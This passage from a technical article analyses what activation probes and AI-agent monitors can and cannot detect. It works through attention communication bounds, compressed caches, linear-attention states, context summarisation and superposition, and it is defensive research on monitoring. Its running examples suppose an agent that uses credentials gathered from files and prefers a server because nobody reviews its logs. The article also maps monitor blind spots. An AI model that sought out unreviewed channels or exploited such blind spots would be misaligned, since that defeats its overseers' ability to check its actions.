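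Alice and Bob can therefore use a layer that detects triples to find out whether they share an item. The query at the first position comes from the number 0, which both know, so Alice needs to send only her sums. Finding out whether they share an item takes $n = (N-1)/2$ bits, so $H(d_h+1)p$ must be at least $n$. The $\log\log N$ in the theorem allows for the precision of the sums they exchange.

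One layer of the 8-billion-parameter model used earlier can deliver 66,048 bits. If we ignore the small allowance for precision, the proof rules out triple detection only for lists of more than about 132,000 numbers. A list of that length is slightly longer than the transcript before step 900.

Pairs are easier because every position has its own query. The query for 5 can specify 7, the number that completes the sum. In a triple, that number also depends on a third number elsewhere in the list, so the query can't specify it in advance.

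### A lookup that depends on another lookup

Peng and colleagues prove a limit for a more familiar task, function composition. Suppose one part of a transcript lists which system each credential opens, and another part lists who is responsible for each system. The question is who is responsible for the system that a particular credential opens. Call the tables $g$ and $f$, so the answer is $f(g(x))$. If each table has $n$ entries and

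$$H(d_h+1)\,p < n\log_2 n,$$

one attention layer cannot answer all such questions correctly at the position of the credential in the question.

The proof uses three people. Faye has table $f$, Grace has table $g$, and Xavier has to answer. Grace may send him anything, so assume she tells him $g(x)$. Faye doesn't know $g(x)$, so her message has to be useful for any entry Xavier might need. There are $n^n$ possible tables $f$, and with fewer than $n\log_2 n$ bits, two different tables must produce the same message. Those two tables differ in some entry, and if Xavier needs that entry, he can't tell which table Faye has.

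For the same layer of 66,048 bits, the theorem applies when $n$ is at least 5,335. With random tables of 10,000 entries, the error formula from Peng and colleagues implies that the layer answers wrongly at least 17% of the time. The inequality they derive it from raises that lower bound to about 43%.

They also remark that the lookup in $g$ adds almost no difficulty. Their argument also applies to a long list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", if the answer must appear at the last token. In a single layer, the query at that token comes from the question mark, which contains no information about Einstein, so the layer would have to retrieve the whole list.

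### What a pooling probe can combine

A pooling probe with attention is a small attention layer, except that it uses the same learned query for every transcript. None of these papers discusses monitors, so the conclusions about probes below extend their proofs. We assume for now that the activations in each half of the transcript contain information only about that half.

A probe with one head gives position $j$ a score $s_j$ for attention and a number $z_j$ for suspicion, and raises an alarm if the weighted average of the $z_j$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Multiplying by the denominator, which is always positive, turns this into

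$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(z_j - \tau) > 0.$$

A probe that adds up a score from each position, where each score depends only on that position's activation, can't even detect that two kinds of event both occurred. Suppose the probe raises an alarm when the total is positive, and two positions each contain either a credential or a login, with everything else fixed. It should raise an alarm when there is one of each, in either order, but not when there are two credentials or two logins. The totals for the two mixed cases have the same sum as the totals for the two unmixed cases, so the mixed totals can't both be positive while the unmixed totals are zero or negative.

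Two heads are enough for this task. One attends to credentials and outputs 1 for them and 0 for everything else, and the other does the same for payroll logins. If relevant positions score 16 higher than the rest, a single one among 126,000 gets 98.6% of a head's attention. The two outputs then add up to at least 1.97 when both events are present and at most 1 when either is missing, so a threshold of 1.5 separates the cases. This assumes clean features, since a few false detections among the 126,000 positions could cause a false alarm.

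In the password example, this probe would detect that the transcript contains both a credential and a payroll login. But an agent with permission to use the payroll database would often produce the same combination. It would be more useful to check whether a password in one of the agent's commands matches any password in the files it opened for other purposes, which is the shared-item question again.

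A two-head probe fails at this with surprisingly few items. It raises an alarm if $N_1/Z_1 + N_2/Z_2 > \tau$, where $N_h$ and $Z_h$ are now the two sums for head $h$, each a single number. Multiplying by both denominators gives

$$N_1 Z_2 + N_2 Z_1 - \tau Z_1 Z_2 > 0.$$

Each of these four numbers is Alice's part plus Bob's part. After multiplying out and collecting terms, the left side is a sum of six products, each of a number from Alice's half and a number from Bob's. Alice's half therefore acts as a point with six coordinates, and Bob's half as a linear classifier with six weights. If Alice has only item $i$, the probe should raise an alarm exactly when Bob also has $i$, so changing Bob's items must produce every possible labelling of Alice's $n$ single-item halves. A linear classifier with six weights can produce every labelling of at most six points.

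With seven or more possible items, a two-head probe must therefore give some wrong answers, regardless of activation width or numerical precision. By the same calculation, a probe with $H$ heads can handle at most $H\,2^H$ items without error, which is 2,048 for eight heads. The proof shows only that the probe fails on some combinations, so its error rate on real transcripts has to be measured.

A more powerful readout helps only to a limited extent. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (Kozachinskiy, 2024) studies a layer of the same form as an attention probe, with one fixed query and a neural network applied to the pooled vector. For this layer to decide whether any two numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero, either the width of the vectors or the size of the network has to grow as a power of $n$, even with unlimited precision. The same holds for function composition.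 Pair detection was easy in the setting Sanford and colleagues studied because each number had its own query, which a probe's pooling step doesn't provide.

Some simpler relations also need several heads. A monitor might check whether the agent made an access without logging it or logged an access it didn't make. This is an exclusive-or (XOR) of two facts, and the adding-up argument shows that one head with a threshold can't compute it. Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, generalise this to parity, which is whether an odd number of $n$ bits are 1. Parity can be computed exactly when the number of heads times the degree of the polynomial applied to their output is at least $n$. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that $k$ heads can compute the parity of $k$ bits but not of $k+1$, even with unlimited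 width or precision. Few monitoring questions depend on whether a long count is odd or even, so the two-bit case is probably the most relevant.

### When the model has already made the comparison

The limits on probes depend on the assumption that activations in the second half contain nothing about the first, but the model's attention heads move such information forward. If a head at step 900 has compared the password with earlier tokens, the activation there may already encode that this string appeared in a file. A probe with a single head can then detect the relation, because it only needs to find one feature at one position.

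Small models can make such comparisons. Bhattamishra and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that checks whether two halves of a text are identical. In the first layer, each position in the second half fetches the corresponding token from the first half and compares it with its own. The second layer pools the results to check for any mismatch. The transformer's width grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, whereas the size of a single-layer transformer must grow in proportion to the length. Sanford and colleagues note that two layers also suffice for the restricted lists in their triple-detection proof, because the first layer can find matching pairs and the second can check whether there are any. If a model has already made the first layer's comparisons, a pooling probe can replace the second layer.

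A transformer needs few layers to match a six-token password. *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) studies how transformers find earlier occurrences of the last $k$ tokens. Without feed-forward layers, two layers with $k$ heads are enough, as are $\lceil\log_2(k+1)\rceil$ layers with one head each. In the one-head design, each layer doubles the number of tokens a position covers. Each position first collects the token before it, then the pair of tokens two places back, so it covers four tokens after two layers. Three layers are enough for six tokens. In experiments with random sequences, standard three-layer models with one head per layer learned patterns that depended on the last eight tokens, the longest tested.

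An 80-layer model can therefore easily detect that a login repeats a string from a configuration file, and training encourages this because earlier occurrences of a string help predict the rest. Training gives less encouragement to compute other relations. Suppose the user said at step 3 which systems were off limits, a file at step 12 shows which system a credential opens, and the agent uses the credential at step 900. To detect whether that system is off limits, the model must compose these facts. The architecture allows this, but training may not have taught the model to do it at the position and layer that the probe reads.

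A probe on a lower layer has a blind spot if the model makes the connection in a higher layer and acts on it. If the model never makes the connection, as in the earlier case where it failed to retrieve the user's instruction, the probe won't report the broken rule either, but this isn't a blind spot.

### How far the proofs reach

The one-layer proofs don't carry over to deep models. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that a small two-layer transformer can decide whether two halves of its input share an item, a task that requires Alice and Bob to exchange $n$ bits. A short exchange therefore can't reproduce everything a two-layer transformer computes. Each position in Bob's half can query Alice's half separately before the second layer combines the answers, so the total number of bits grows with the number of positions. Sanford and colleagues conjecture that triple detection on unrestricted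 lists stays hard for multi-layer transformers, but they give only an informal argument.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit for several layers that doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. Their task is a chain of $L$ lookups in which each result determines where to look next. The prompt lists the tables in reverse, with the one needed last at the start. As with the password's keys at step 12, the model processes each table before it knows which entry will matter, and it can't revise that work later. They prove that $L$ layers fail when

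$$H d_h p \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $n$ is the length of the prompt. One more layer makes the task easy, because the last position can then do the lookups one after another.

For two layers with $H d_h p = 65{,}536$, this theorem applies only to prompts of at least $2^{4096}$ tokens, or about $10^{1{,}233}$. It shows that depth matters in principle, but it places no limit on what an 80-layer model can do with a million tokens.

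Later papers extend the method without making it practical for monitors. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) covers models that mix ordinary attention with linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the past. A model with $L-1$ ordinary layers cannot compute a chain of $L$ lookups, even with $2^{3L^2}$ linear layers after each ordinary layer. The prompts in that proof can be as long as $(H d_h p)^{4\cdot 16^L}$ tokens. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) uses the communication model of Chen and colleagues to derive width limits for a related task called iterated index.

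Other results cover any fixed number of layers but depend on conjectures about computation. Peng and colleagues consider whether a chain of permitted steps of any length leads from one state to another. If a widely believed conjecture about memory-limited computation is true, no transformer of fixed depth can always answer this question for long enough inputs. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) explains that, under a different conjecture, the number of layers must grow with the number of lookups in a chain, although the argument doesn't determine how quickly.

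Written reasoning removes much of the difficulty. Chen and colleagues show that a small one-layer transformer can complete their chain of $L$ lookups if it writes down each intermediate result, because each new token can start a new query. Peng and colleagues prove that one layer sometimes needs a number of written steps proportional to $\sqrt{n/(H d_h p)}$. But with the constant in their proof and $H d_h p = 65{,}536$, the bound exceeds one step only when the table has more than about 650 million entries. Writing also helps the monitor. If the agent writes that a credential opens the payroll database, a probe can look for that statement at one position, and a monitor of the transcript can read it.

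Only some of the bounds depend on precision. With unlimited precision, one head can recognise a palindrome by adding up the differences between mirrored digits, each multiplied by a different power of ten. The total is zero only if every pair matches. Kozachinskiy points out that this takes about $n$ bits of precision, and that with few bits the width has to grow as a power of $n$. Finding two numbers that add up to zero is hard even with unlimited precision if the readout is small. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) uses a related argument to prove that small one-layer transformers can't detect triples.

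Trained models can fail on inputs far shorter than those a proof rules out. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers to check whether strings of two kinds of brackets, nested at most two deep, were correctly matched. A one-layer model of width 256 was nearly perfect up to length 100 but struggled with longer strings, while a two-layer model of width 64 was nearly perfect up to 400, the longest length tested. They also proved that a one-layer model can do this task only if its width times its number of heads is at least $(N-1)/(3(p+\log_2 N))$, where $N$ is the string length and $p$ is the number of bits of precision. At length 400 with 32-bit numbers, this minimum is about 3.3, so the bound doesn't explain why the model of width 256 struggled.

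## How do attention designs that compress the past change what can be read?

The examples so far mostly assume that every layer stores keys and values for every token. Many models released in 2026 store much less, because long agent runs would otherwise fill the memory of the machines that serve them. Depending on the design, information about step 12 has fewer ways to reach step 900, and a monitor can read different things.

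### Sharing and shrinking keys and values

Llama-3-70B already compresses the past mildly through grouped-query attention, in which groups of query heads share keys and values. Separate keys and values for all 64 heads would take 2.6 megabytes per token instead of 328 kilobytes. Sharing also limits the information a token can make available to later tokens. The eight value vectors that a layer stores for a password token contain 1,024 numbers in total, while the activation they are computed from contains 8,192. A probe on the activation at step 12 may therefore detect something that no head at a later token can copy from that layer.

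Latent attention goes further. It stores one short vector $c_j$ per token and computes every head's key and value from it:

$$c_j = W_D\, x_j, \qquad k_j^{(h)} = W_{UK}^{(h)} c_j, \qquad v_j^{(h)} = W_{UV}^{(h)} c_j.$$

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses this in 24 of its 93 layers, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a technical guide from the developers of software that runs the model, gives the storage as 1.125 kilobytes per token in each of these layers, enough for 576 two-byte numbers. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* describes the same size in the earlier Kimi Linear, where the stored numbers are the latent vector and a short extra key. Storing separate keys and values for K3's 96 heads would take 24,576 numbers per token in each layer.

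If two tokens have the same stored vector, no head in that layer can tell them apart. But the vector's small size helps a monitor, because a linear probe on it needs only 576 weights. The vector also contains everything that later tokens can read about its token in that layer.

### Windows

In a sliding-window layer, each token attends only to the most recent tokens. Google's Gemma 4 31B has 50 of these layers, each with a 1,024-token window, and 10 global layers that attend to the whole context, according to *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026).

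Information can travel further than one window by passing through intermediate tokens, but fifty window layers can carry it about 51,000 tokens at most. The password is 124,000 tokens away from the login, so unless the agent writes it down again, the information must pass through at least one global layer to get there.

A probe can still work on a window layer, since the residual stream there contains whatever the global layers below have added. A monitor that searches the cache loses more, because an old token has only 40 keys left, four in each global layer, compared with 640 in Llama-3-70B. Gemma's global keys are four times as long as Llama's, at 512 numbers each, which may make up for some of the loss.

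### Selecting a few tokens

Other designs keep an entry for every token or small group of tokens but read only a few of them. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an indexer, a small scoring network with its own queries $q^I$ and keys $k^I$. At position $t$, it gives the stored entry $s$ the score

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_h w_{t,h}\, \max\left(0,\; q^{I}_{t,h} \cdot k^{I}_s\right),$$

and the layer's attention heads read only the entries with the highest scores. DeepSeek-V4 also merges tokens before storing them. In some layers, one entry of 512 numbers stands for 128 tokens, and each number is a weighted average over those tokens. A six-token password shares that entry with 122 other tokens, so a monitor might detect a credential there without being able to recover its characters. Other layers merge only four tokens at a time.

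The successor, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), drops the 128-token entries but stores even less. Only four of its 40 layers compute new global entries, and the layers above them reuse those entries. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one per token, for an average of 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes 288 bytes for 512 four-bit numbers and their scaling factors, plus 68 bytes for the indexer's key. The total is 890 bytes per token, 368 times less than in Llama-3-70B. A six-token password still gets 5,340 bytes, although 13 bytes would be enough to record it.

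The tighter limit is on reading, because at each position a layer reads at most 512 global entries and the latest 128 tokens. Most layers reuse a selection from a lower layer, so 38 layers depend on only eight selections. In the upper half of the model, the first selection also restricts later layers to a pool of at most 16,384 positions. If the password is not in that pool, no layer in the upper half can read it from the cache at the current position.

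The selections also give a monitor a record of what the model could have read. Softmax over the full context gives every token some weight, but here a monitor could save the eight short lists of selections for each token and check whether the configuration file appears in any of them. However, an entry on a list may have received almost no attention, and a file on none of the lists may still have influenced the model through an intermediate token.

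DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also limits which layers a monitor can read. To save computation, the model processes most of a prompt in only the lower 20 layers. It runs the upper 20 layers on just the last 128 tokens of the prompt and computes those layers' global entries from the output of layer 20. Tool results are part of the prompt, so a probe on layer 25 would have no activations to read for most of a long configuration file. The position that Dong and colleagues probed, just before the agent starts to write, does pass through every layer.

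Selecting whole blocks of tokens can hide a short event. *DashAttention* notes that some designs summarise each block by averaging its keys. Suppose a 64-token block contains the six password tokens, and each of them scores 10 higher than the other tokens. The block's average score is then only 0.94 higher than an ordinary block's. DeepSeek's pool avoids this because it ranks blocks by their highest-scoring position.

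Selection is spreading to other models. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, replaces K3's 24 latent layers with layers that read at most 2,048 positions per query.

### One matrix for the whole past

The other 69 layers of Kimi K3 use linear attention, which stores no list of tokens at all. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MHLA*, derive the basic version by replacing the exponential in softmax with a product $\phi(q_t)\cdot\phi(k_j)$, where $\phi$ turns a vector into one with positive entries. The query then no longer depends on $j$ and can move outside the sum:

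$$\sum_{j\le t} \big(\phi(k_j)\cdot\phi(q_t)\big)\, v_j = \Big(\sum_{j\le t} v_j\,\phi(k_j)^{\top}\Big)\,\phi(q_t) = S_t\,\phi(q_t).$$

If each vector has $d$ numbers, $S_t$ is a $d \times d$ matrix. The denominator needs another $d$ numbers, so a head stores $d^2+d$ numbers however long the context is. For each new token, the model adds $v_t\,\phi(k_t)^{\top}$ to the matrix and can then discard the key and value.

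In linear attention, the matrix of attention weights before normalisation is the product of an $n \times d$ matrix and a $d \times n$ matrix, so its rank is at most $d$. In softmax attention, a similar limit applies to the logarithms of the weights, but taking exponentials can raise the rank to $n$. If each of $n$ queries reads a different single token, the weight matrix has rank $n$, so a linear head with $d=128$ can produce this pattern exactly for at most 128 tokens.

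When there are more tokens than dimensions, the tokens' contributions interfere. SGLang's guide shows this interference in a state that holds two values, $v_a$ and $v_b$, under keys of length 1. A query equal to the first key returns $v_a + \cos\theta\, v_b$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the keys. Random keys in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.09, positive or negative. If the values are similar in size and unrelated in direction, 1,000 other tokens would produce noise about 2.8 times as large as the password's value, and 126,000 would make it about 31 times as large.

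Current models reduce this interference by erasing. *SinkState* (2026) describes the shared pattern, in which the model lets the old state decay and then adds one product of a value and a key. In Kimi K3 the update is

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(a_t)\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}.$$

The vector $a_t$ contains a fading factor between 0 and 1 for each dimension of the key, and $\beta_t$ sets how much of the content stored under the current key the model replaces. If an administrator changes the payroll password and the model stores the new one under the same key, with $\beta_t$ close to 1, the state returns almost only the new password. An ordinary cache would still contain both.

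Fading limits memory even without new passwords. Half of a value remains after 124,000 tokens only if the fading factor averages about 0.999994 per token. With an average of 0.999, nothing measurable would remain.

### How large the state is

Each linear head in Kimi K3 stores a $128 \times 128$ matrix. With 96 heads in each of 69 layers, these matrices hold 108.5 million numbers in total. SGLang gives the size as about 54 megabytes on each of eight processors, which implies four bytes per number.

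The table compares the models at step 900 of the password example, with 126,000 tokens in the context.

| Model | Layers that can read step 12 from a token cache | Bytes per token | Token cache | Fixed-size storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80 of 80 | 327,680 | 41 GB | none |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10 of 60 | 81,920 | 10.3 GB | 0.84 GB of windows |
| Kimi K3 | 24 of 93 | 27,648 | 3.5 GB | 0.43 GB of states |
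| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38 of 40, if selected | 890 | 0.11 GB | about 0.003 GB of windows |

K3's states contain about 3.5 billion bits, roughly 200 times as many as a transcript of a million arbitrary tokens. One layer's state alone contains 50 million bits, three times as many as the transcript. If K3's states lose the password, interference and fading are therefore more likely causes than a lack of space. The smaller models in *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) have less room. Each of their layers stores 262,144 numbers, which at four bytes each take up about half as much space as the transcript.

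### What a fixed state provably can't look up

Bhattamishra and colleagues prove a limit for any model that carries the past only in a fixed-size state, including linear attention. The model reads $N$ symbols and then a position, and must output the symbol at that position. If the symbols are bits, there are $2^N$ possible lists. Any two of them differ somewhere, and the question may be about that place, so each list must lead to a different state. A state of $m$ numbers with $p$ bits each therefore needs

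$$m\,p \ge N.$$

A one-layer transformer can do the same task with a width proportional to $\log N$, because it keeps all the tokens and can label their positions with nearly perpendicular vectors. The gap is similar for finding the stored example closest to a new one, which a two-layer transformer can do. Fixed-state models have the advantage in the nested-bracket task described earlier, which they can do with a state of constant size.

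The lookup theorem depends on the question coming after the list. If the model were given the position to look up in advance, it would need to store only one symbol. For a state the size of K3's, the theorem rules out lookup only in lists of more than 3.5 billion bits, and K3 also has attention layers.

Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, argued more broadly that no model whose running time grows much more slowly than the square of the input length can find the most similar pair among many documents. Their proof assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI disproved a weaker hypothesis that the strong one implies, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so the proof no longer supports their claim.

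### Facts in the cache, behaviour in the state

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, studied Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, which combine attention with fixed-size states. To test what each kind of memory contributes, they let a model read a context, erased either the attention cache or the states, and then asked it a question.

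With only the cache, the models kept 64 to 98% of their accuracy at looking up items in a short dictionary or list, but with only the states, their accuracy fell to zero. When following instructions about which language to use, they kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy with only the states and about 1% with only the cache. A model with only the cache could correctly identify French as the language requested in the context, but it kept answering in English.

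Erasing one memory puts the model in an unnatural condition, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the cache from one context with the states from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer gave the fact from the first context in the language requested in the second.

The states also produced false memories. After reading a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "pillow", models with only the states often reported that "sleep" had been on it. A monitor that reads only the states might likewise report a password when the agent had read only about accounts and logins. A monitor that reads only the attention cache could miss a persona or other pattern of behavior that the states maintain. Both risks are inferences from short synthetic tasks, and Afendulev and colleagues left trained probes to future work.

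Ordinary probes on the residual stream can work in such models. In the prompt-injection study by Dong and colleagues, the best probe for Qwen3.5-9B read the second layer. The Qwen3.5 family has three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. If the linear-attention layers come first in each group, as in Kimi K3, information about the injection reached that probe only through fixed-size states.

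### Reading the state directly

A monitor can read a whole fixed-size state, and the compute this takes doesn't grow with the transcript. A simple probe could compute $u^{\top} S_t\, w$, which applies the query $w$ to the state and measures the result along the direction $u$. For one head in K3, this probe has 256 learned numbers, compared with 16,384 for an unrestricted linear probe. The model overwrites the state at every token, so the monitor has to read or copy it before the next one.

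In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) tested a dictionary on these states. The method trains a sparse autoencoder whose directions are matrices of the form $v w^{\top}$, the same form as the model's own updates. Young replaced single updates in Qwen3.5-0.8B with the best-matching dictionary entry. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, the replacement changed the model's next-token probabilities less than deleting the update did. The figure for the smaller Mamba-2-370M was 88.1%.

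This is good evidence that individual updates have structure that a dictionary can learn, but the method is not yet reliable. The same training recipe did no better than chance in a test on Qwen3.5-4B, and fewer than 1% of dictionary entries matched between training runs. Young tested whether entries could replace updates, which is easier than detecting from the accumulated state that an agent saw a password 124,000 tokens earlier.

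Mixing may also make features harder to interpret. Nagaraj, Oruganti and Joshi (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Mamba-130m, a fixed-state model, and Pythia-70m, a transformer. Pythia had separate features for different formatting oddities, while Mamba's features combined unrelated ones. The study compared only one small model of each kind, so the difference may have other causes.

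### When the agent deletes its own past

When the context gets too long, agent software may have the model summarise the earlier steps, then delete them and continue from the summary. Some systems instead hide old tool outputs, which is as efficient as summarising, according to work cited in *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026).

Suppose the software replaces the first 800 steps with a 2,000-token summary and recomputes the cache and states from the new context. Any information the model then has about step 12 must come from the summary, which can contain at most 34,000 bits. If two different histories lead to the same summary and the same later text, all the activations at step 900 are identical, so no activation monitor can distinguish the two histories. A monitor that reads the summary has all the information about them that the model has.

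This can still create a blind spot. In the earlier example, the agent preferred a server because nobody reviewed its logs. If the summary contains only "use server B for uploads", the original reason still affects what the agent does at step 900, but no live activation contains it. A monitor could have looked for the reason while the model was writing the summary. Later, it would need a saved copy of the old text or cache. With the text, it can run the model again to recompute the activations. DeepSeek keeps the global cache of V4.1-Flash for at least 72 hours so that later requests can reuse it, and a monitor with access to the cache could query it then.

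## Why can information be present in an activation and still not be readable?

Even if a trace of the configuration file survives to step 900 in the activation vector that a monitor reads, the monitor may fail to detect it because the vector also holds many other features. A feature is any property of the text that the model represents, such as "this is in French" or "this file contains a credential". The model stores these features in superposition, so their directions overlap. Whether a monitor can recover one of them depends on how many others are active and how the monitor decodes the vector.

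### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and a single number to store them in. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work it out in full. Let $f_1$ be 1 if the text contains a credential and 0 otherwise, and let $f_2$ do the same for French. Each is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, and the model stores

$$h = f_1 - f_2.$$

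One way to decode this is with a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The decoder estimates $f_1$ as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. Both estimates are right unless both features are active. In that case $h$ is 0 and the decoder reports neither. The share of each feature's variance that the decoder explains is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p},$$

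which is 0.99 when each feature is active 1% of the time and approaches 1 as the features get rarer.

The best linear decoder explains exactly half the variance in $f_1$, however rare the features are. Its estimate of $f_1$ is $p + h/2$. With $p = 0.01$, that is 0.51 for a credential ($h=1$), 0.01 for ordinary English ($h=0$) and −0.49 for French ($h=-1$). The estimates for English and French should be equal because neither text contains a credential, but a linear function with the same value at $h=0$ and $h=-1$ must also have that value at $h=1$.

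A monitor usually has to report only whether a feature is present, and a threshold is enough for that here. A probe that raises an alarm when $h > 0.5$ makes exactly the same mistakes as the ReLU, so a linear probe that estimates a feature's value badly may still detect the feature well. Shi and colleagues also warn against inferring from a low linear score that a feature is absent.

A French text with a credential gives $h = 0$, the same as an English text without one. No decoder can distinguish these two cases from $h$, and neither can the rest of the model if it receives only this number. The information that distinguishes them is lost, whereas the half that the linear decoder misses is present but harder to extract.

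The example comes from research that began with the toy models of Elhage and colleagues in 2022. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and reconstruct it with a linear map, a bias and a ReLU. The networks gave some features a dimension of their own, packed others into shared directions and dropped the rest. Some of the packed features formed opposite pairs, as above, and others formed triangles or pentagons. In a triangle, three features lie in a plane, 120° apart. If only one is active, its readout is 1 and the other two are each −½, which the ReLU sets to zero. If all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero.

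### Interference

With many features, the usual model of an activation is a weighted sum,

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ its strength. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, illustrate this with an image model. They added its activation for a picture of an elephant to its activation for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the activation for a picture of both.

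A linear probe $w$ for feature $i$ responds with

$$w \cdot x = f_i\,(w \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} f_j\,(w \cdot a_j).$$

The first term is the signal and the second is interference from every other active feature. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. If 50 features of strength 1 are active in random directions, their contributions mostly cancel and leave interference of about $\sqrt{50} \times 0.016 = 0.11$, which is small compared with a signal of 1. But if all 50 contributions have the same sign, they add up to 0.78, enough on their own to exceed a probe's threshold of 0.5. Much of the theory is about whether a decoder has to work only when interference mostly cancels or also when it all adds up.

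The best probe direction for a feature has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features that are likely to be active, so it can differ from the feature's own direction. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) construct arrangements in which every probe works even though it is almost perpendicular to the feature it detects. A direction that changes the model's behaviour when added to the residual stream may therefore be a poor probe.

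### The width that each decoder needs

Garg and colleagues ask how wide a vector must be for one fixed set of linear probes to recover all $m$ features to within an error $\varepsilon$, whichever $k$ of them are active. For a fixed error, they prove that a width of order $k^2 \log m$ is enough and that a width of order

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

is necessary.

The first half of the proof assumes that every pair of directions has a cosine below $\varepsilon/k$. Then $k$ active features can't produce interference above $\varepsilon$, even if their contributions all have the same sign. Random directions have cosines that small once the width is of order $(\log m)/(\varepsilon/k)^2$, which is where the $k^2$ comes from.

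The second half of the argument uses an $m \times m$ table of every probe's response to every feature. Each probe's response to its own feature is on the diagonal and must be close to 1. In a space of width $D$, the table has rank at most $D$, and a theorem by Noga Alon implies that a low-rank table with ones on its diagonal has a large entry off the diagonal. The same is true for any large enough subset of the features, so every such subset contains a pair that interferes. A counting theorem about graphs then shows that there are enough of these pairs that some probe responds to at least $2k$ other features, each by more than $\varepsilon/k$ in magnitude. At least $k$ of those responses have the same sign. If $k$ features with same-sign responses are active and no others are, the probe's error exceeds $\varepsilon$.

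A threshold was enough in the two-feature example, but it doesn't remove the $k^2$. Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same lower bound for probes that only have to classify each feature as present or absent, including probes with an offset and a ReLU.

Most inputs cause less interference than the worst case. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes which features are active and then draws all the directions at random. Interference is then a sum of random terms that grows as $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$, and a linear decoder succeeds with high probability at a width of order $k \log m$. Some combinations of features will still fail, and the theorem doesn't apply if someone chooses the combination after seeing the directions.

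Sparse optimisation, which is not restricted to linear decoding, searches for the feature strengths with the smallest total size that reproduce the activation exactly. Classical results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that with suitable directions, a width of order $k\log(m/k)$ is enough to recover every combination of $k$ features.

A nonlinear decoder can avoid false alarms that a linear readout would raise, because it accounts for features it has already detected. Suppose an activation contains only the credential feature, at strength 1, and the direction for phone numbers has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the credential direction. A linear readout along the phone-number direction gives 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 produces a false alarm. An iterative decoder first finds the best match, the credential, and subtracts it from the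 activation, which reduces the phone-number readout to 0.

The last column of the table gives the effect of going from 50 to 100 active features out of 100,000.

| Decoder | What the guarantee covers | Order of the width | Effect of doubling $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Every combination of $k$ features | Between $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$ and $k^2 \log m$ | 3.1 to 4 times wider |
| Linear | One given combination, with high probability | $k\log m$ | 2 times wider |
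| Sparse optimisation | Every combination of $k$ features | $k\log\frac{m}{k}$ | 1.8 times wider |

### 100,000 features, 50 of them active

Vompa's theorem comes with explicit constants. Without noise, all $m$ estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, with a failure probability of at most $\delta$, if

$$D \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

With 100,000 features, 50 of them active, an error of 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%, the first factor is $100/0.25 = 400$ and the logarithm is $\ln(20{,}000{,}000) = 16.8$, so the width must be about 6,700. Llama-3-70B's vectors are wide enough, with 8,192 numbers, but Llama-3.1-8B's have only 4,096. Doubling the number of active features raises the requirement to about 13,400, which neither model meets. Doubling the total number of features instead adds only about 280.

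The other two decoders need very different widths in this example. The random construction of Garg and colleagues, with its own constants, takes about 460,000 dimensions to cover every combination of 50 features. Giving each feature its own dimension would take only 100,000, so the construction saves no dimensions at this level of activity. For sparse optimisation, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, found in simulations that recovery began to work at about $2k\ln(m/k)$ dimensions, which is 760 here.

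A monitor rarely needs all 100,000 features. If it looks for one feature, chosen in advance, the term $2m$ in the formula becomes 2 and the width falls to about 2,100. But a monitor of a long task has to read that feature at every position. For the total chance of an error anywhere in 126,000 tokens to stay at 1%, the same argument gives a width of about 6,800. Reading one feature throughout the transcript is therefore about as demanding as reading every feature at a single position. (This is an upper estimate, because errors at neighbouring positions often coincide.)

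### Directions in trained models

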